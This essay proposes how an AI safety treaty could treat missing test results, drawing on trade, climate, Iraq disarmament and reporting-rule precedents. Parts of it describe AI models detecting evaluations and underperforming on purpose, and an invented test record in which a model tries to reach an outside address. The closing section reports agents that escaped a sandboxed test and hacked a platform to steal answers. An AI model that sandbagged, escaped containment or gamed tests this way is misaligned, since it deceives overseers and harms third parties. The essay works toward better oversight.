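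Other rulings limit which facts officials may choose. Ramanujan (2015), in *Guest Post*, traces these limits through a 2005 case about Mexican duties on American rice and a 2014 case about American duties on Indian steel. He was a lawyer for one of the parties in the steel case. In both cases, the Appellate Body required officials to use facts that "reasonably replace" the missing information. In the steel case, it added that officials may consider a company's refusal to cooperate when choosing among the available facts, but they must aim for an accurate result and cannot base their finding on the refusal alone.

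Whether officials may deliberately choose the worst fact remains unsettled. The Appellate Body avoided the question in 2001. In 2017 it considered a complaint from China about 73 American decisions made over more than 12 years. In those decisions, the Commerce Department had chosen adverse facts every time it found that a group of exporters had not cooperated. The judges held that this practice was a general rule and that China could challenge the rule itself. They did not decide whether the rule was legal, because the panel below had made no findings on how the department chose its facts.

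### Whether the threat made companies answer

The evidence on whether these rules improved reporting is mixed. Michael Andrews, a trade official writing in the New Zealand Journal of Public and International Law (2008), summarises research by the economist Michael Moore on American cases from 1980 to 1994. The average margin was 22% for companies that cooperated and 70% for those judged on substituted facts. In principle, that gap is a strong incentive to cooperate, although part of it may reflect companies that stayed silent because their true margins were high. In the 1980s, Commerce used substituted facts for only about 16% of final margins, so most companies gave it usable answers.

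The WTO rules of 1994 were supposed to restrain the use of substituted facts, but Moore found that the number of American cases using them rose afterwards. Even Japanese companies with long experience of the system appeared to withhold data, which Moore took as a sign that they doubted that cooperating would help. Answering was also expensive. Before 1994, companies had to complete 200-page questionnaires on short deadlines and present their accounts in the American style.

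A worse default encourages a company to answer honestly only if the company expects officials to accept its answer. Here the officials who judged the answers worked for the competing industry's home government. If rival states judged one another's AI test reports, a state with a good score might reasonably fear that its rivals would reject its report.

### The Kyoto Protocol's conservative numbers

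Under the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty, international teams of experts judged countries' emissions reports, following rules on how pessimistic to be. The treaty limited the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialised countries, initially for 2008 to 2012, and let them trade emission allowances. Each country filed an annual inventory of its emissions. If an estimate was missing or did not follow the agreed methods, the review team first asked the country to correct the problem. If the country didn't, the team calculated a replacement estimate, called an adjustment.

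The team started with its best estimate from data such as fuel or livestock statistics, then multiplied it by a "conservativeness factor" based on how uncertain the estimate was. The parties adopted the table of factors in 2005.

| Uncertainty of the estimate | Factor for emissions in 2008–2012 | Factor for emissions in the base year |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | 1.02 | 0.98 |
| 10% to 30% | 1.06 | 0.94 |
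| 30% to 50% | 1.12 | 0.89 |
| 50% to 100% | 1.21 | 0.82 |
| Over 100% | 1.37 | 0.73 |

The base-year factors are below 1 because a country's limit was a percentage of its emissions in the base year, usually 1990. A lower base-year figure meant a lower limit, so the factors in both columns worked against the country with the gap.

Suppose a country reports 100 million tonnes for 2009 but leaves out one source. The reviewers estimate that source at 6 million tonnes, with an uncertainty between 50% and 100%, so they multiply it by 1.21. They add the resulting 7.26 million tonnes to the country's total, which becomes 107.26 million.

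In that example, the country would have lost its right to trade allowances. A party lost this right if its adjusted total exceeded its reported total by more than 7% in any one year, or if the yearly percentages added up to more than 20 over the commitment period. The estimate before multiplication, 6 million tonnes, would have kept the country below the limit. A party could also lose the right by filing its inventory more than six weeks late, by omitting a source that made up at least 7% of its emissions, or by needing an adjustment for the same key source three years in a row, if that source made up at least 2% of its emissions.

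A country could rebut an adjustment by submitting a better estimate, even in a later year. If it disputed the reviewers' calculation, the treaty's Compliance Committee decided the matter. A gap in the country's reporting was enough to trigger an adjustment, so no one had to prove that the country had hidden anything.

The factors were also moderate. They corresponded to roughly the 75th percentile of the likely range of true emissions, so there was about a one in four chance that true emissions were higher still. A country that knew its emissions were in that top quarter did better by leaving the gap and accepting the adjustment, unless the adjustment endangered its trading rights.

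Losing trading rights did seem to prompt a country to fix its reporting. In April 2008 the Compliance Committee suspended Greece from trading because its arrangements for compiling inventories did not meet the rules. Greece reorganised them, and the committee restored its rights that November. This is good evidence that the sanction mattered to Greece, but the case concerned the whole reporting system, so it is weaker evidence of the effect of individual adjustments. The sanction also works only on countries that want to trade.

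### The EU's marked-up defaults

The European Union's carbon border levy applies a similar idea to companies. Since January 2026, importers of goods such as steel, cement, aluminium and fertiliser have been liable for the emissions released in making them. An importer can declare the foreign plant's actual emissions, if an accredited verifier has checked them, or use a default value that the Commission sets for each product and country of origin. Where the Commission lacks reliable data for a country, it uses the average for the ten exporting countries with the highest emission intensities.

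The Commission adds a mark-up to make the default unattractive. Under the rules it adopted in December 2025, the mark-up for most goods is 10% in 2026, 20% in 2027 and 30% from 2028, while for fertilisers it is 1%. Suppose making a tonne of steel in a certain country emits 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide on average. The default is then 2.2 tonnes in 2026, 2.4 in 2027 and 2.6 from 2028. A plant that emits 2.3 tonnes is better off using the default in 2026 but reporting its actual emissions from 2027. A plant that emits 3 tonnes is always better off using the default, because even the highest default understates its emissions.

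The levy therefore leads to disclosure of emissions from the cleaner plants but not the dirtiest ones, much as a developer that withholds a bad score can be mistaken for one that never tested its model. The Commission could correct this by basing the default on the average for plants that don't disclose, which is higher than the country's average, but it would need data on those plants. It is too early to know how many importers will report actual emissions, since the first annual declarations under the full system aren't due until 2027.

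The table compares the schemes.

| Scheme | Trigger | Who decides | How to rebut it | Effect on reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference at the ICJ and WTO | A refusal, or evidence only one state can reach | Judges, who may decline | Produce the document or other evidence | Little sign of any |
| Facts available | Necessary information missing or late; in the US, lack of best effort for adverse facts | Officials of the importing country | Submit usable data within a reasonable period | Most companies answered, but some still withheld data |
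| Kyoto adjustments | An estimate missing or badly made | International experts, then a committee | Submit a better estimate | Greece repaired its system after a suspension |
| EU border levy | No verified figure | The Commission, in advance | Supply verified emissions | Too early to tell |

### Choosing a default for a safety test

An AI treaty could combine a fixed default, as in the Kyoto and EU schemes, with the procedural safeguards of trade law. The default could be the score of the model's previous version, a pessimistic estimate from comparable models, or the worst score on the scale.

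The previous version's score is the easiest to find and the easiest to exploit, because a state would report the new version's score only if it was better. Adding a mark-up to the old score would help only with small deteriorations, and new versions of AI models sometimes gain abilities that the old ones lacked.

An estimate from comparable models is closest to the Kyoto method, but its uncertainty would often be in Kyoto's top band. Reviewers can calculate carbon dioxide emissions fairly precisely from the amount of coal a country burned, whereas no similar formula links a model's size or training to whether it will leave its closed test environment. Multiplying by a factor can also produce an impossible score on a bounded scale. If comparable models complete 80% of the tasks in a hacking test, a factor of 1.37 would give the unreported model a score of nearly 110%. A percentile avoids this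 problem because it always corresponds to a possible score.

In the earlier example, where scores from 1 (dangerous) to 5 (safe) are equally likely, Kyoto's percentile corresponds to a score of 2. If every point matters to a state, giving silent states a default score of 2 leads those with a 3, 4 or 5 to disclose it, but lets a state with a 1 gain a point by staying silent. A default of 1 removes that gain.

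The choice of default score matters less if the treaty uses the score only to decide whether a state may deploy the model. If the pass mark is 3, a default of 2 blocks deployment just as a 1 would, so a state can't get a dangerous model approved by hiding its score. The Kyoto and EU schemes had to set their default numbers more carefully because each additional tonne counted. For a deployment decision, the simplest default is to treat a model with no reported result as not having passed.

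If the treaty treated a missing result as a finding about the model, it would not meet the trade judges' demand for accuracy. The treaty should instead record the result as missing and bar deployment until someone supplies one. Nobody would then have to accuse the state of concealment, which international judges have been reluctant to do.

The steel cases suggest how to apply the default fairly. The treaty body should say exactly which results it needs and accept late results that it can still verify. If a developer refuses to give its government the data, the body should ask the developer directly before it blames the government. The state's rivals should not staff the body, given how little exporters trusted Commerce. Even with these safeguards, the body could withhold approval from an untested model in the meantime, since the default protects other states whatever the reason for the delay.

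Kyoto's limits on accumulated adjustments are also worth copying. One missing result may be an accident, but if a state relied on defaults for a large share of its models, other states would have little idea of what it was building. The treaty could suspend some benefit of membership once that share passed a fixed limit, and restore it when the state filed the missing results or let an independent team run the tests. The state would have to value that benefit, as Greece valued its right to trade emissions under Kyoto.

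## Iraq's missing weapons records and the risk of a false presumption

A mistaken presumption under the trade or climate rules costs a company or a government money, but the consequences in Iraq's case were far worse. Iraq's declarations to the United Nations left large quantities of banned weapons unaccounted for, and several governments concluded that it was hiding them. A US-led coalition invaded in March 2003. Investigators later concluded that Iraq had destroyed the weapons in 1991.

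### A duty to declare and a secret destruction

After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 687 on April 3, 1991. The resolution required Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and any missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, and it created an inspection body, UNSCOM. Iraq had 15 days to declare the location, amount and type of everything it held, according to UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events*. It could not freely export oil again until it had disarmed.

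In its first declaration, filed on April 18, 1991, Iraq admitted to chemical weapons and missiles but denied having biological or nuclear weapons programmes. Its officials later told the inspectors that it had also kept some undeclared weapons for about two months. According to the CIA's *Regime Strategic Intent* (2004), the inspections were more thorough than Iraq's leaders had expected, so in July Saddam Hussein ordered his son-in-law, Hussein Kamal, to have large numbers of undeclared weapons destroyed in secret.

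Resolution 687 required Iraq to disarm under international supervision. Iraq instead destroyed weapons in secret, which got rid of them, as the Council wanted, but also removed the proof. It kept no adequate record of what it had destroyed, and it got rid of many older records too. *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003), by UNMOVIC, the body that replaced UNSCOM, reports that Iraq said it had destroyed its 1990 records on VX, a nerve agent, and offered as support handwritten notes of spoken orders to destroy any evidence of VX. One of Saddam's advisers later compared the damage done by the secret destruction to that of invading Kuwait.

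### Whether an omission was enough

UN inspectors left Iraq in December 1998 and did not return until November 2002. That month the Security Council adopted Resolution 1441, which gave Iraq a "final opportunity" to comply and 30 days to file a complete new declaration. Under paragraph 4, "false statements or omissions" in the declaration "and failure by Iraq at any time to comply" would be a further material breach (a serious violation). The US government held that Iraq's violations authorised it to use force, so it mattered whether "and" meant that a false declaration was a further material breach only if Iraq also failed to comply.

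The Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the US executive branch, concluded in *Whether False Statements or Omissions in Iraq’s Weapons of Mass Destruction Declaration* (2002) that an omission alone was enough for a further breach. American courts sometimes read "and" as "or" when a text's purpose requires it. If a breach required both a false or incomplete declaration and a failure to cooperate, the office argued, Iraq could file a truthful declaration and then attack the inspectors without committing one. The office also cited a United Nations press release that summarised the paragraph as covering "any false statement or omission".

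The example of attacking inspectors is persuasive, but it shows only that a refusal to cooperate must count by itself, not that an omission must. For omissions, the lawyers' example was a state that cooperates with inspectors but discloses nothing, which is much more than a gap. The press release supports them better, though the Council voted on the resolution and not on the summary. The lawyers also said they were not addressing what counts as an omission, so their opinion attached a very serious consequence to a term that might cover a lost logbook as well as a hidden missile.

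There was also disagreement over who would decide whether a breach had occurred. Paragraph 4 referred breaches to the Council "for assessment", but the Office of Legal Counsel had advised that the US President could make that determination. The new resolution that the United States and Britain drafted in 2003 accused Iraq of both omissions and failure to cooperate, according to the text published by CBS News, so it would have satisfied either reading of what counted as a breach. An AI treaty could avoid these disputes by stating whether an omission is enough, whether it has to be deliberate, and who decides.

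### What the inspectors could not account for

Iraq delivered its declaration on December 7, 2002. Twelve days later the chief inspectors called it inadequate. Over the following months they reported that Iraq cooperated well on procedure, such as access to sites, but offered little evidence that it had disarmed, according to the Congressional Research Service (2003).

On March 6, 2003, UNMOVIC grouped about 100 unresolved issues into 29 clusters. The most alarming concerned anthrax. Iraq said it had made 8,445 litres in total and had destroyed what remained in the summer of 1991 at Al Hakam, its main biological weapons plant. UNMOVIC had information pointing to about 7,000 litres more, and calculated that the fermenters at two plants could have produced that much in the first two weeks of 1991. It also believed that Iraq had moved about 10,000 litres away from Al Hakam before the war. Iraq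 was cleaning the plant in June because it expected inspectors, so it was unlikely to have brought the anthrax back in July to destroy it. UNMOVIC concluded that there was a "strong presumption" that about 10,000 litres had not been destroyed and might still exist.

Other gaps came from simple arithmetic. Inspectors estimated what Iraq might still have by starting with what it had made or bought and subtracting what it had used and what it had destroyed:

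possible remaining stock = acquired − used − destroyed

If records of use or destruction disappear, inspectors can subtract fewer weapons from the total, so the possible stock grows even though no weapon has been added. An Iraqi Air Force document showed 6,526 fewer chemical bombs dropped in the war with Iran than Iraq had declared. Iraq replied that the document left out three airbases whose records had been destroyed in 1991. Nobody could trace 550 artillery shells filled with mustard gas, either. Iraq eventually suggested that its figures had been approximations.

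The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, judged in the key findings issued with *Regime Strategic Intent* in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and had not resumed production. It found only a small number of old, abandoned chemical munitions. Iraq also appeared to have destroyed its biological weapons in 1991 and 1992, and probably its bulk biological agent, though the group could not document complete destruction. The nuclear programme had ended in 1991.

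The group also learned that Iraqi staff had concealed how they moved and destroyed the bulk biological agent, and that until the war Iraq kept giving the UN information it knew was false. UNMOVIC was therefore right to doubt Iraq's account of the anthrax. But a false account of how something was destroyed is weak evidence that it still exists. A state could likewise lie about how it lost a test log, perhaps to protect a negligent official, even if the log contained no bad score.

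### Why Iraq could not or would not clear itself

The goldsmith in *Armory* could have ended the presumption against him by producing the stones. UNMOVIC offered Iraq a similar option when it asked Iraq to hand over any remaining anthrax or provide evidence of its destruction. A country with no anthrax and no records could do neither, so, as in the Bayes calculation above, its failure to do so would be weak evidence that it still had anthrax.

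Iraq did try to find physical evidence. By March 3, 2003, its workers had dug up eight complete bombs, 94 base plates and over 250 fragments at a firing range where it said it had destroyed its biological bombs. UNMOVIC doubted this would settle the matter, partly because different versions of the bomb had indistinguishable base plates. Iraq also proposed to measure how much VX it had dumped in the ground, but the inspectors were not confident that anyone could measure it accurately enough.

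Saddam may also have preferred to leave some doubt about whether Iraq had banned weapons. The Iraq Survey Group concluded that he saw Iran as his main enemy and believed that the UN's failure to reach a verdict made Iran hesitate. He feared that inspections would expose how weak Iraq was. The group's head, Charles Duelfer, found that Saddam was deliberately ambiguous mainly to deter Iran, according to the US-funded broadcaster RFE/RL. Many senior Iraqi officers were unsure until late 2002 whether the country had such weapons.

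The explanation that Saddam was bluffing relies heavily on interviews with prisoners who feared prosecution. One former minister said that Saddam never spoke openly of bluffing, and Iraq's formal declarations denied that it had any banned weapons, which doesn't fit well with a bluff. Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, puts more weight on a dilemma Iraq had created for itself, in which new admissions made the UN less likely to lift sanctions but continued denial also kept them in place. Saddam also had trouble controlling his subordinates. According to the Belfer Center's summary of a seminar she gave, also titled *Cheater's Dilemma*, officials behaved as if they had something to hide even after he ordered them to cooperate fully in August 1995.

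Both accounts could be partly true, but they suggest different remedies. If the trap explains Iraq's behaviour, a treaty should leave a state that corrects an old report better off than one that keeps quiet. If fear of Iran explains it, keeping the evidence confidential would not have been enough, because a public finding that Iraq had disarmed would have revealed to Iran what Saddam wanted to hide.

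### Why the suspicion was still reasonable

Iraq had earned much of the distrust. It hid its biological programme from inspectors for four years and disguised Al Hakam as a civilian plant. By early 1995 UNSCOM had gathered overwhelming evidence of the programme. On July 1 Iraq admitted producing biological agents on a large scale, but still denied putting them into weapons. After Hussein Kamal defected to Jordan in August, Iraq blamed him for the concealment, handed over boxes of documents stored at his chicken farm, and disclosed much more about its biological work. War on the Rocks' *The Icarus Trap* points out that these revelations deepened the belief that Iraq had more to hide.

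Iraq's later conduct did little to change that impression. It named fewer than 132 experts who had worked on chemical weapons, while UNMOVIC had records of more than 325 people in research or responsible production posts at a single site. Inspectors found an undeclared drone with a wingspan of more than seven metres. One of Iraq's declared missiles had flown 183 kilometres in tests, beyond the 150-kilometre limit. After the war, the Iraq Survey Group found that the intelligence service had run undeclared laboratories until 2003 and that an official had kept bacterial seed stocks. Saddam had also hoped to rebuild his arsenal once sanctions ended.

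Under a rule that gave Iraq the benefit of every doubt, inspectors would have missed its biological programme. The gaps in Iraq's records justified intrusive inspections but were poor evidence of stockpiles. On March 7, 2003, the chief UN inspector, Hans Blix, said that with active Iraqi help the main remaining tasks would take "not years, nor weeks, but months", as reported in Scoop's *Blix welcomes accelerated cooperation by Iraq, but says unresolved issues remain*. The invasion began less than two weeks later. More time might not have resolved every question about 1991, but UNMOVIC expected that monitoring Iraq's current activities could provide some of the missing confidence.

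### Innocent silences about AI tests

A state could be silent about an AI safety test for innocent reasons that resemble Iraq's. It may have lost the test logs because a developer deleted them to save space, suffered a cyberattack or went out of business. It may have the result but keep it secret for defence reasons. The state may also never have been able to run the test, a situation with no close parallel in Iraq. For example, its companies may adapt models built elsewhere, and it may have no specialists who can safely check whether a model helps with making pathogens.

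Four procedural protections would reduce the risk of punishing such a state:

- **Notice.** The treaty body tells the state exactly which result is missing and what would satisfy the requirement. A 1999 Security Council resolution required a "clearly defined and precise" statement of Iraq's remaining tasks, which UNMOVIC understood as protection against "moving of the goalposts".
- **Time to cure.** The state has a fixed period in which to supply the result without a penalty.
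- **Right of rebuttal.** The state can offer other evidence, and the treaty body has to give reasons if it rejects it.
- **Inspection before sanction.** A missing result authorises an inspection. The treaty body may impose a sanction only if the state refuses the inspection or the inspectors find a violation.

Which protection helps most depends on the reason for the silence.

| Reason for silence | Most useful protection | What would settle the matter | Remaining difficulty |
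|---|---|---|---|
| Lost logs | Time to cure, then rebuttal | A new test run on the same version of the model | The state may not have kept that version |
| No capacity to test | Notice well before the deadline, and time to cure | A test run by another state or an independent team | The state must let outsiders use the model |
| Secrecy for defence reasons | Confidential rebuttal, then inspection | Inspectors examine the result and publish only whether the model meets the treaty's standard | Even a bare verdict may help a rival |

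Lost test logs should be the easiest missing records to deal with, because testers can often repeat a test, whereas nobody could repeat Iraq's destruction of its weapons in 1991. If the state has also lost the old version of the system, testers can use the current version, which is the one that could cause harm.

A state without the capacity to test cannot easily prove that it never ran a test, just as Iraq could not prove that it had no anthrax. It shouldn't have to, because an independent test would provide the missing result whether or not the state had run one before. The time allowed for supplying that result has to be long enough for the state to find a tester, but it needs an end date, or a state that can test could claim indefinitely that it can't.

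Defence secrecy is harder to handle because the state withholds the result deliberately. It already knows the result is missing, so notice doesn't help, and extra time doesn't change its reasons. A reason code such as "confidential" would at least distinguish a withheld result from a lost one. Inspectors could then check the result in private, but publishing even their verdict could expose a weakness, as Saddam feared would happen with Iran. If a model's pass on a hacking test were published, rivals would learn that the model is a weak attacker. A published verdict would reveal less if it covered only safeguards, such as whether the model stays in its closed environment.

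States hiding bad scores would use the same excuses. A state could claim to have lost a log it deleted on purpose, or call an embarrassing result a military secret. The protections would give it some time, but each ends with somebody running the test or examining the result. If the model must stay out of use until then, the guilty state gains little from the delay. A treaty could also shorten the time to cure for states that have already submitted false reports, as Iraq had.

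Iraq formally had several of these protections. Resolution 1441 gave it notice and 30 days to file, and inspectors were working in the country when the declaration arrived. But UNMOVIC's detailed list of what Iraq could do about each cluster of issues was dated March 6, two weeks before the invasion. The Congressional Research Service reported that Council members broadly agreed Iraq had not cooperated fully but disagreed about whether to continue inspections or go to war. An AI treaty would need to set in advance how long an inspection may last and who decides when it has failed.

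## What a required report on each test run would contain

Iraq couldn't account for its weapons partly because it had kept no adequate record of destroying them. An AI treaty could reduce the risk of a similar gap by requiring a standard record of every test run, made at the time. The record described here has eleven fields, and each blocks a way of making a dangerous model look safe without saying anything false.

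Many of the fields have precedents. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) is a checklist for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It draws on consultation with 23 experts from governments, civil society, universities and AI companies. Other fields resemble requirements in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary Code of Practice that developers of the most advanced models can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act.

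### Which model, which test and which tester

A developer could test a cautious version of a model and release a different one. A version number such as "4.2" doesn't prevent this, because the developer can give it to any file. The form should therefore include a fingerprint, a short string of characters computed by a standard formula from the model's weights, which are the numbers that determine how it behaves. Changing a single weight changes the fingerprint. Nobody can work out the weights from the fingerprint, so a state can publish it without revealing them. An inspector with access to the released model can then check whether it is the one on the form. Dastra's *Model Documentation Form*, a copy of a form that accompanies the EU Code, already has entries for a unique identifier and for evidence of the model's authenticity.

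The fingerprint should also cover the model's standing instructions and filters, because changing these can alter its behaviour even when the weights stay the same. Even a harmless correction would then produce a new fingerprint, so the treaty has to say which changes require a new test.

The report should also identify the test by name, version and fingerprint. McCaslin and colleagues cite OpenAI's report on its o3 model, which used a published test that OpenAI had changed from multiple-choice to open-ended questions. OpenAI wanted to make the test harder and more realistic, but another developer could make a test easier and keep the name. A fingerprint of the question file would show that the test had changed without revealing the questions, which developers could use to train their models.

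The report would give the run's start and end dates, so that a state couldn't present an old result as a current one. The dates would also show whether the developer had the result before it decided to release the model. The report would identify the tester, the tester's employer and whoever paid for the work, and state how much access the tester had. A company then couldn't pass off an in-house test as an independent one, and other states could see if the company changed testers after a bad result.

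### The conditions of the test

The form should list each safeguard and say whether it was on or off. Tests of dangerous abilities are most informative with the blocking filters off, because someone who steals the model or gets round the filters will be able to use it without them. McCaslin and colleagues count publishing results only from models with safeguards already applied as selective reporting. Tests of how the model behaves, such as whether it leaves its closed environment, should run with the same safeguards as in actual use.

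Testers can draw out more of a model's abilities by giving it tools, better instructions, more computing time or extra training on similar tasks. A tester who does little of this will get a low score from a capable model. The form should record all four so readers can judge whether the testers tried as hard as an attacker would. The EU Code requires developers to match the efforts of the people likely to misuse the model.

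The number of attempts at each task matters just as much. Suppose a model solves a task on 10% of attempts and the attempts are independent. The chance that it succeeds at least once in k attempts is:

1 − 0.9^k

If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is about 65%. A developer could truthfully report 10%, while an attacker who can keep trying and can tell when an attempt has worked would have a much higher chance of success.

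Some models detect that they are being tested and may behave differently. The EU Code counts it as deception if a model detects an evaluation and deliberately underperforms. For this field, testers would count the attempts in which the model's written reasoning mentions that it might be in a test, say how they searched for such remarks, and compare the model's behaviour in those attempts with its behaviour in the rest. A developer whose model behaves well only when it suspects a test would then have to report that pattern along with the good behaviour. A count of zero is weak evidence that the model did not suspect a test, since it could do so without writing it down.

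### Scores, stopped runs and earlier runs

The form should give the result for every task as well as the average, because an average can hide an important success. A model that fails 59 of 60 tasks in a biology test averages below 2%, but the task it solved might be the step that most novices fail.

A developer who sees a run going badly could halt it, blame a technical fault and start again. The form should therefore include the point at which any stopped run ended, the score up to then and the reason for stopping.

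Each report should list all earlier runs of the same test on that version of the model and the versions it came from. This would discourage a state from running a test twenty times and filing only the best result. If a model passes only one run in five by chance, the probability that it passes at least one of twenty is 1 − 0.8^20, or about 99%. Each run should also have a serial number, so that a missing run would be easy to notice. A state could still leave a run out of the numbering, and only outside checks could reveal that.

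### An invented record

The record below is invented, as are the model, the test and the treaty. The test has 60 hacking tasks, and the treaty bars deployment of any model that solves more than 15 of them at least once in ten attempts at each.

| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Model version and fingerprint | Model H, version 4.2; 7c1e09ab… |
| Test identity and version | Network intrusion test, version 3.1; d40b77e2… |
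| Dates | March 3 to 5, 2028 |
| Tester | Developer's own staff, with full access |
| Safeguards | Request filter off; network isolation on |
| Tools and effort | Command line and code editor; up to four hours per attempt; standard instructions; no extra training |
| Attempts | 10 per task, 600 in total |
| Scores | 72 of 600 attempts succeeded; 21 of 60 tasks solved at least once; task-by-task results: C (confidential) |
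| Signs of test awareness | Found in 90 attempts, of which 3 succeeded; 69 of the other 510 succeeded |
| Stopped runs | This run completed; staff ended 6 attempts after the model tried to reach an outside address |
| Prior runs | Run 1: 24 of 60 tasks solved. Run 2: server fault after 11 tasks, 6 solved |

A press release could truthfully say that the model succeeded on 12% of attempts. The full record shows that it solved 21 tasks, which is over the limit, and that it solved even more in run 1.

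The model succeeded on about 14% of attempts when it didn't mention a test and 3% when it did. It may have been holding back, but the tasks that looked most artificial may also have been the hardest. When the server failed in run 2, the model had solved over half the tasks it had tried, compared with 35% and 40% in the complete runs. The higher rate would have an innocent explanation if the easy tasks came first, and inspectors could check the order of the tasks and the server's own log.

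### Codes for an empty field

The "C" in the record is a reason code. Governments already use such codes in the greenhouse gas tables they file under the Paris Agreement. Guidelines they adopted in 2018 require a country with no number for a cell to enter a code giving the reason. The table lists the five general codes and a possible equivalent of each for AI tests.

| Paris code | Meaning in a climate table | Equivalent for an AI test | Response of the treaty body |
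|---|---|---|---|
| NO (not occurring) | The country has no such activity | The state has no model of the kind the test covers | Accept it, with occasional checks |
| NA (not applicable) | The activity exists but doesn't emit this gas | The test doesn't suit the model, such as an image test for a text-only model | Check the model's description |
| NE (not estimated) | There may be emissions, but nobody has calculated them | Nobody has run the test | Bar deployment until someone runs it |
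| IE (included elsewhere) | The figure is under another heading | The result is in another record, such as a partner state's | Find that record |
| C (confidential) | Publication would reveal a secret | The state has the result but won't publish it | Inspect it in private |

Another code, FX, marks where a developing country has used the flexibility the rules give countries with limited capacity. The AI equivalent would be "unable to test", which should lead to an offer of an independent test. An AI form would also need a code for "lost", because a state that ran a test and lost the result may still have evidence that inspectors can examine.

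The Paris guidelines limit the use of "not estimated" for emissions that a country treats as too small to matter. A source qualifies only if its likely emissions are below 0.05% of the national total or 500,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, whichever is lower. All such sources together must stay below 0.1% of the total. A country that emits 400 million tonnes could leave out sources of up to about 200,000 tonnes each and about 400,000 tonnes in total. Developing countries that need flexibility may use limits twice as high.

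This works because a country can roughly estimate what it is leaving out. Nobody can similarly estimate the result of a safety test that hasn't been run, so an AI treaty can't excuse a missing test on the ground that its result would have been unimportant. The treaty could instead limit how many required tests a state may mark "not tested", or attach a consequence to each test marked that way.

Reason codes distinguish between reasons for silence only if states use them honestly. In the earlier example, five of every seven silent states had run no test and two were hiding bad scores. If both of those two write "not tested", a rival reading that code still faces a two in seven chance that it hides a bad score. But the two states have now made a false statement, which other states can punish if they find out. If this risk leads one of them to write "confidential" instead, the share of "not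 tested" entries that hide a bad score falls to one in six.

Some states that write "confidential" are protecting real secrets, so the code is poor evidence about the score. But it shows that a result exists and that inspectors can ask to see it. A state could instead publish a range where that would reveal less than the exact score.

### What nil reports have achieved for biological weapons

A nil report applies the same idea to a whole form. This idea has had a long test under the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975 and has no verification system. Its members agreed in 1986 to exchange information every year about activities that might otherwise arouse suspicion. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Guide to Participating in the Confidence-Building Measures of the Biological Weapons Convention* (2015) describes the current forms, which cover high-security laboratories,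 biological defence research, disease outbreaks, publications, laws, past weapons programmes and vaccine plants. Each state should file by April 15 for the previous calendar year.

On a cover page, a state can mark each form "Nothing to declare" or "Nothing new to declare", giving the year of its last declaration if it chooses the second. This lets readers distinguish a state with no vaccine plant from one that ignored the question. But the cover page has no option for a government that hasn't checked, so a state might mark "Nothing to declare" after a careful search or without searching at all.

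A "nothing new to declare" option would be risky for AI tests, because a state could keep choosing it for years while developers replaced the models. An AI form could allow it only if the fingerprints of both the model and the test were unchanged.

Many states don't file at all. A record 113 states filed in 2024, according to CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025), but that was only about 60% of the convention's membership, which stood at 189 by August 2025. Shearer, Potter and colleagues report in *BWC confidence-building measures* that in every year before 2021, fewer than half of the members filed. According to the UN guide, all members must take part, but Shearer and colleagues found that members disagree about whether filing is required or only encouraged.

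Nobody is formally responsible for compiling or analysing the forms, and outsiders can't easily do it because only 31 of the 104 submissions for 2023 that Shearer and colleagues counted were public. A state therefore loses little by filing nothing, and may never learn whether anybody read the answers it prepared carefully. Filling in the form still has some value for the government itself, since, as CBW Events points out, collecting the answers lets it check that it knows what is happening in its own laboratories. An AI form would similarly make a government ask its developers what they have tested.

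The convention's experience suggests that a form alone is not enough. A "nothing to declare" box makes non-filing visible, but under the convention a missing form has no set consequence. An AI treaty would need to treat a missing form at least as strictly as a form full of "not tested" entries, or states would prefer not to file.

### What developers have to report now

Current rules apply to companies, and none requires a separate record of each run. *California SB 53* (2025) covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Before or when they release a new or substantially changed model, those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They must also send a state office regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

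New York's RAISE Act requires the same transparency reports (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). The law takes effect on January 1, 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

The EU Code goes considerably further. Developers who sign it agree to send the EU's AI Office "all results" of evaluations relevant to large-scale risks, and to explain how testers ran and scored the evaluations and drew out the model's abilities. If no independent evaluator took part, the developer must justify this.

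| Rules or standard | What the developer reports about tests | Treatment of omitted tests |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Public summaries of risk assessments and their results | No duty to list them, but a ban on materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk |
| RAISE Act | The same contents as in California | No duty to list them in the transparency report |
| EU Code | All relevant results, with methods and samples | Omitting a relevant result breaks the commitment |
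| STREAM checklist | Model version, safeguards, effort, scores and number of runs | No question about tests left out of the report |

California's ban on misleading statements might apply to a company that publicises a good result on one test and hides a worse result on another. But the ban exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and a company could summarise an assessment without mentioning every test behind it.

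The weak point of the EU rule is the word "relevant", since the developer is the first to judge which evaluations qualify. The AI Office has some means of checking that judgment, because developers must keep a detailed description of the evaluations they conducted under the chapter, with the results, for at least ten years after the model goes on the market, and must provide it on request.

SB 53 and the EU Code each contain a rule that works something like a reason code, but neither rule covers a test that the company never mentions. Under SB 53, a company that redacts a document must describe what it removed and why, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the full text for five years. Under the EU Code, a company that lacks some of the required information about a serious incident must say so in its incident report.

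### The breach that fell below the threshold

Developers also have to report some incidents, but a breach in the summer of 2026 exposed a large gap in these rules. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes the breach, which happened while OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model. Researchers had switched off the filters that block high-risk requests and put the agents in an environment without internet access. The agents used a previously unknown software flaw to get online, then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to the test.

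Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI disclosed its role five days later. At a hearing on August 10, a California official said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to Mission Local.

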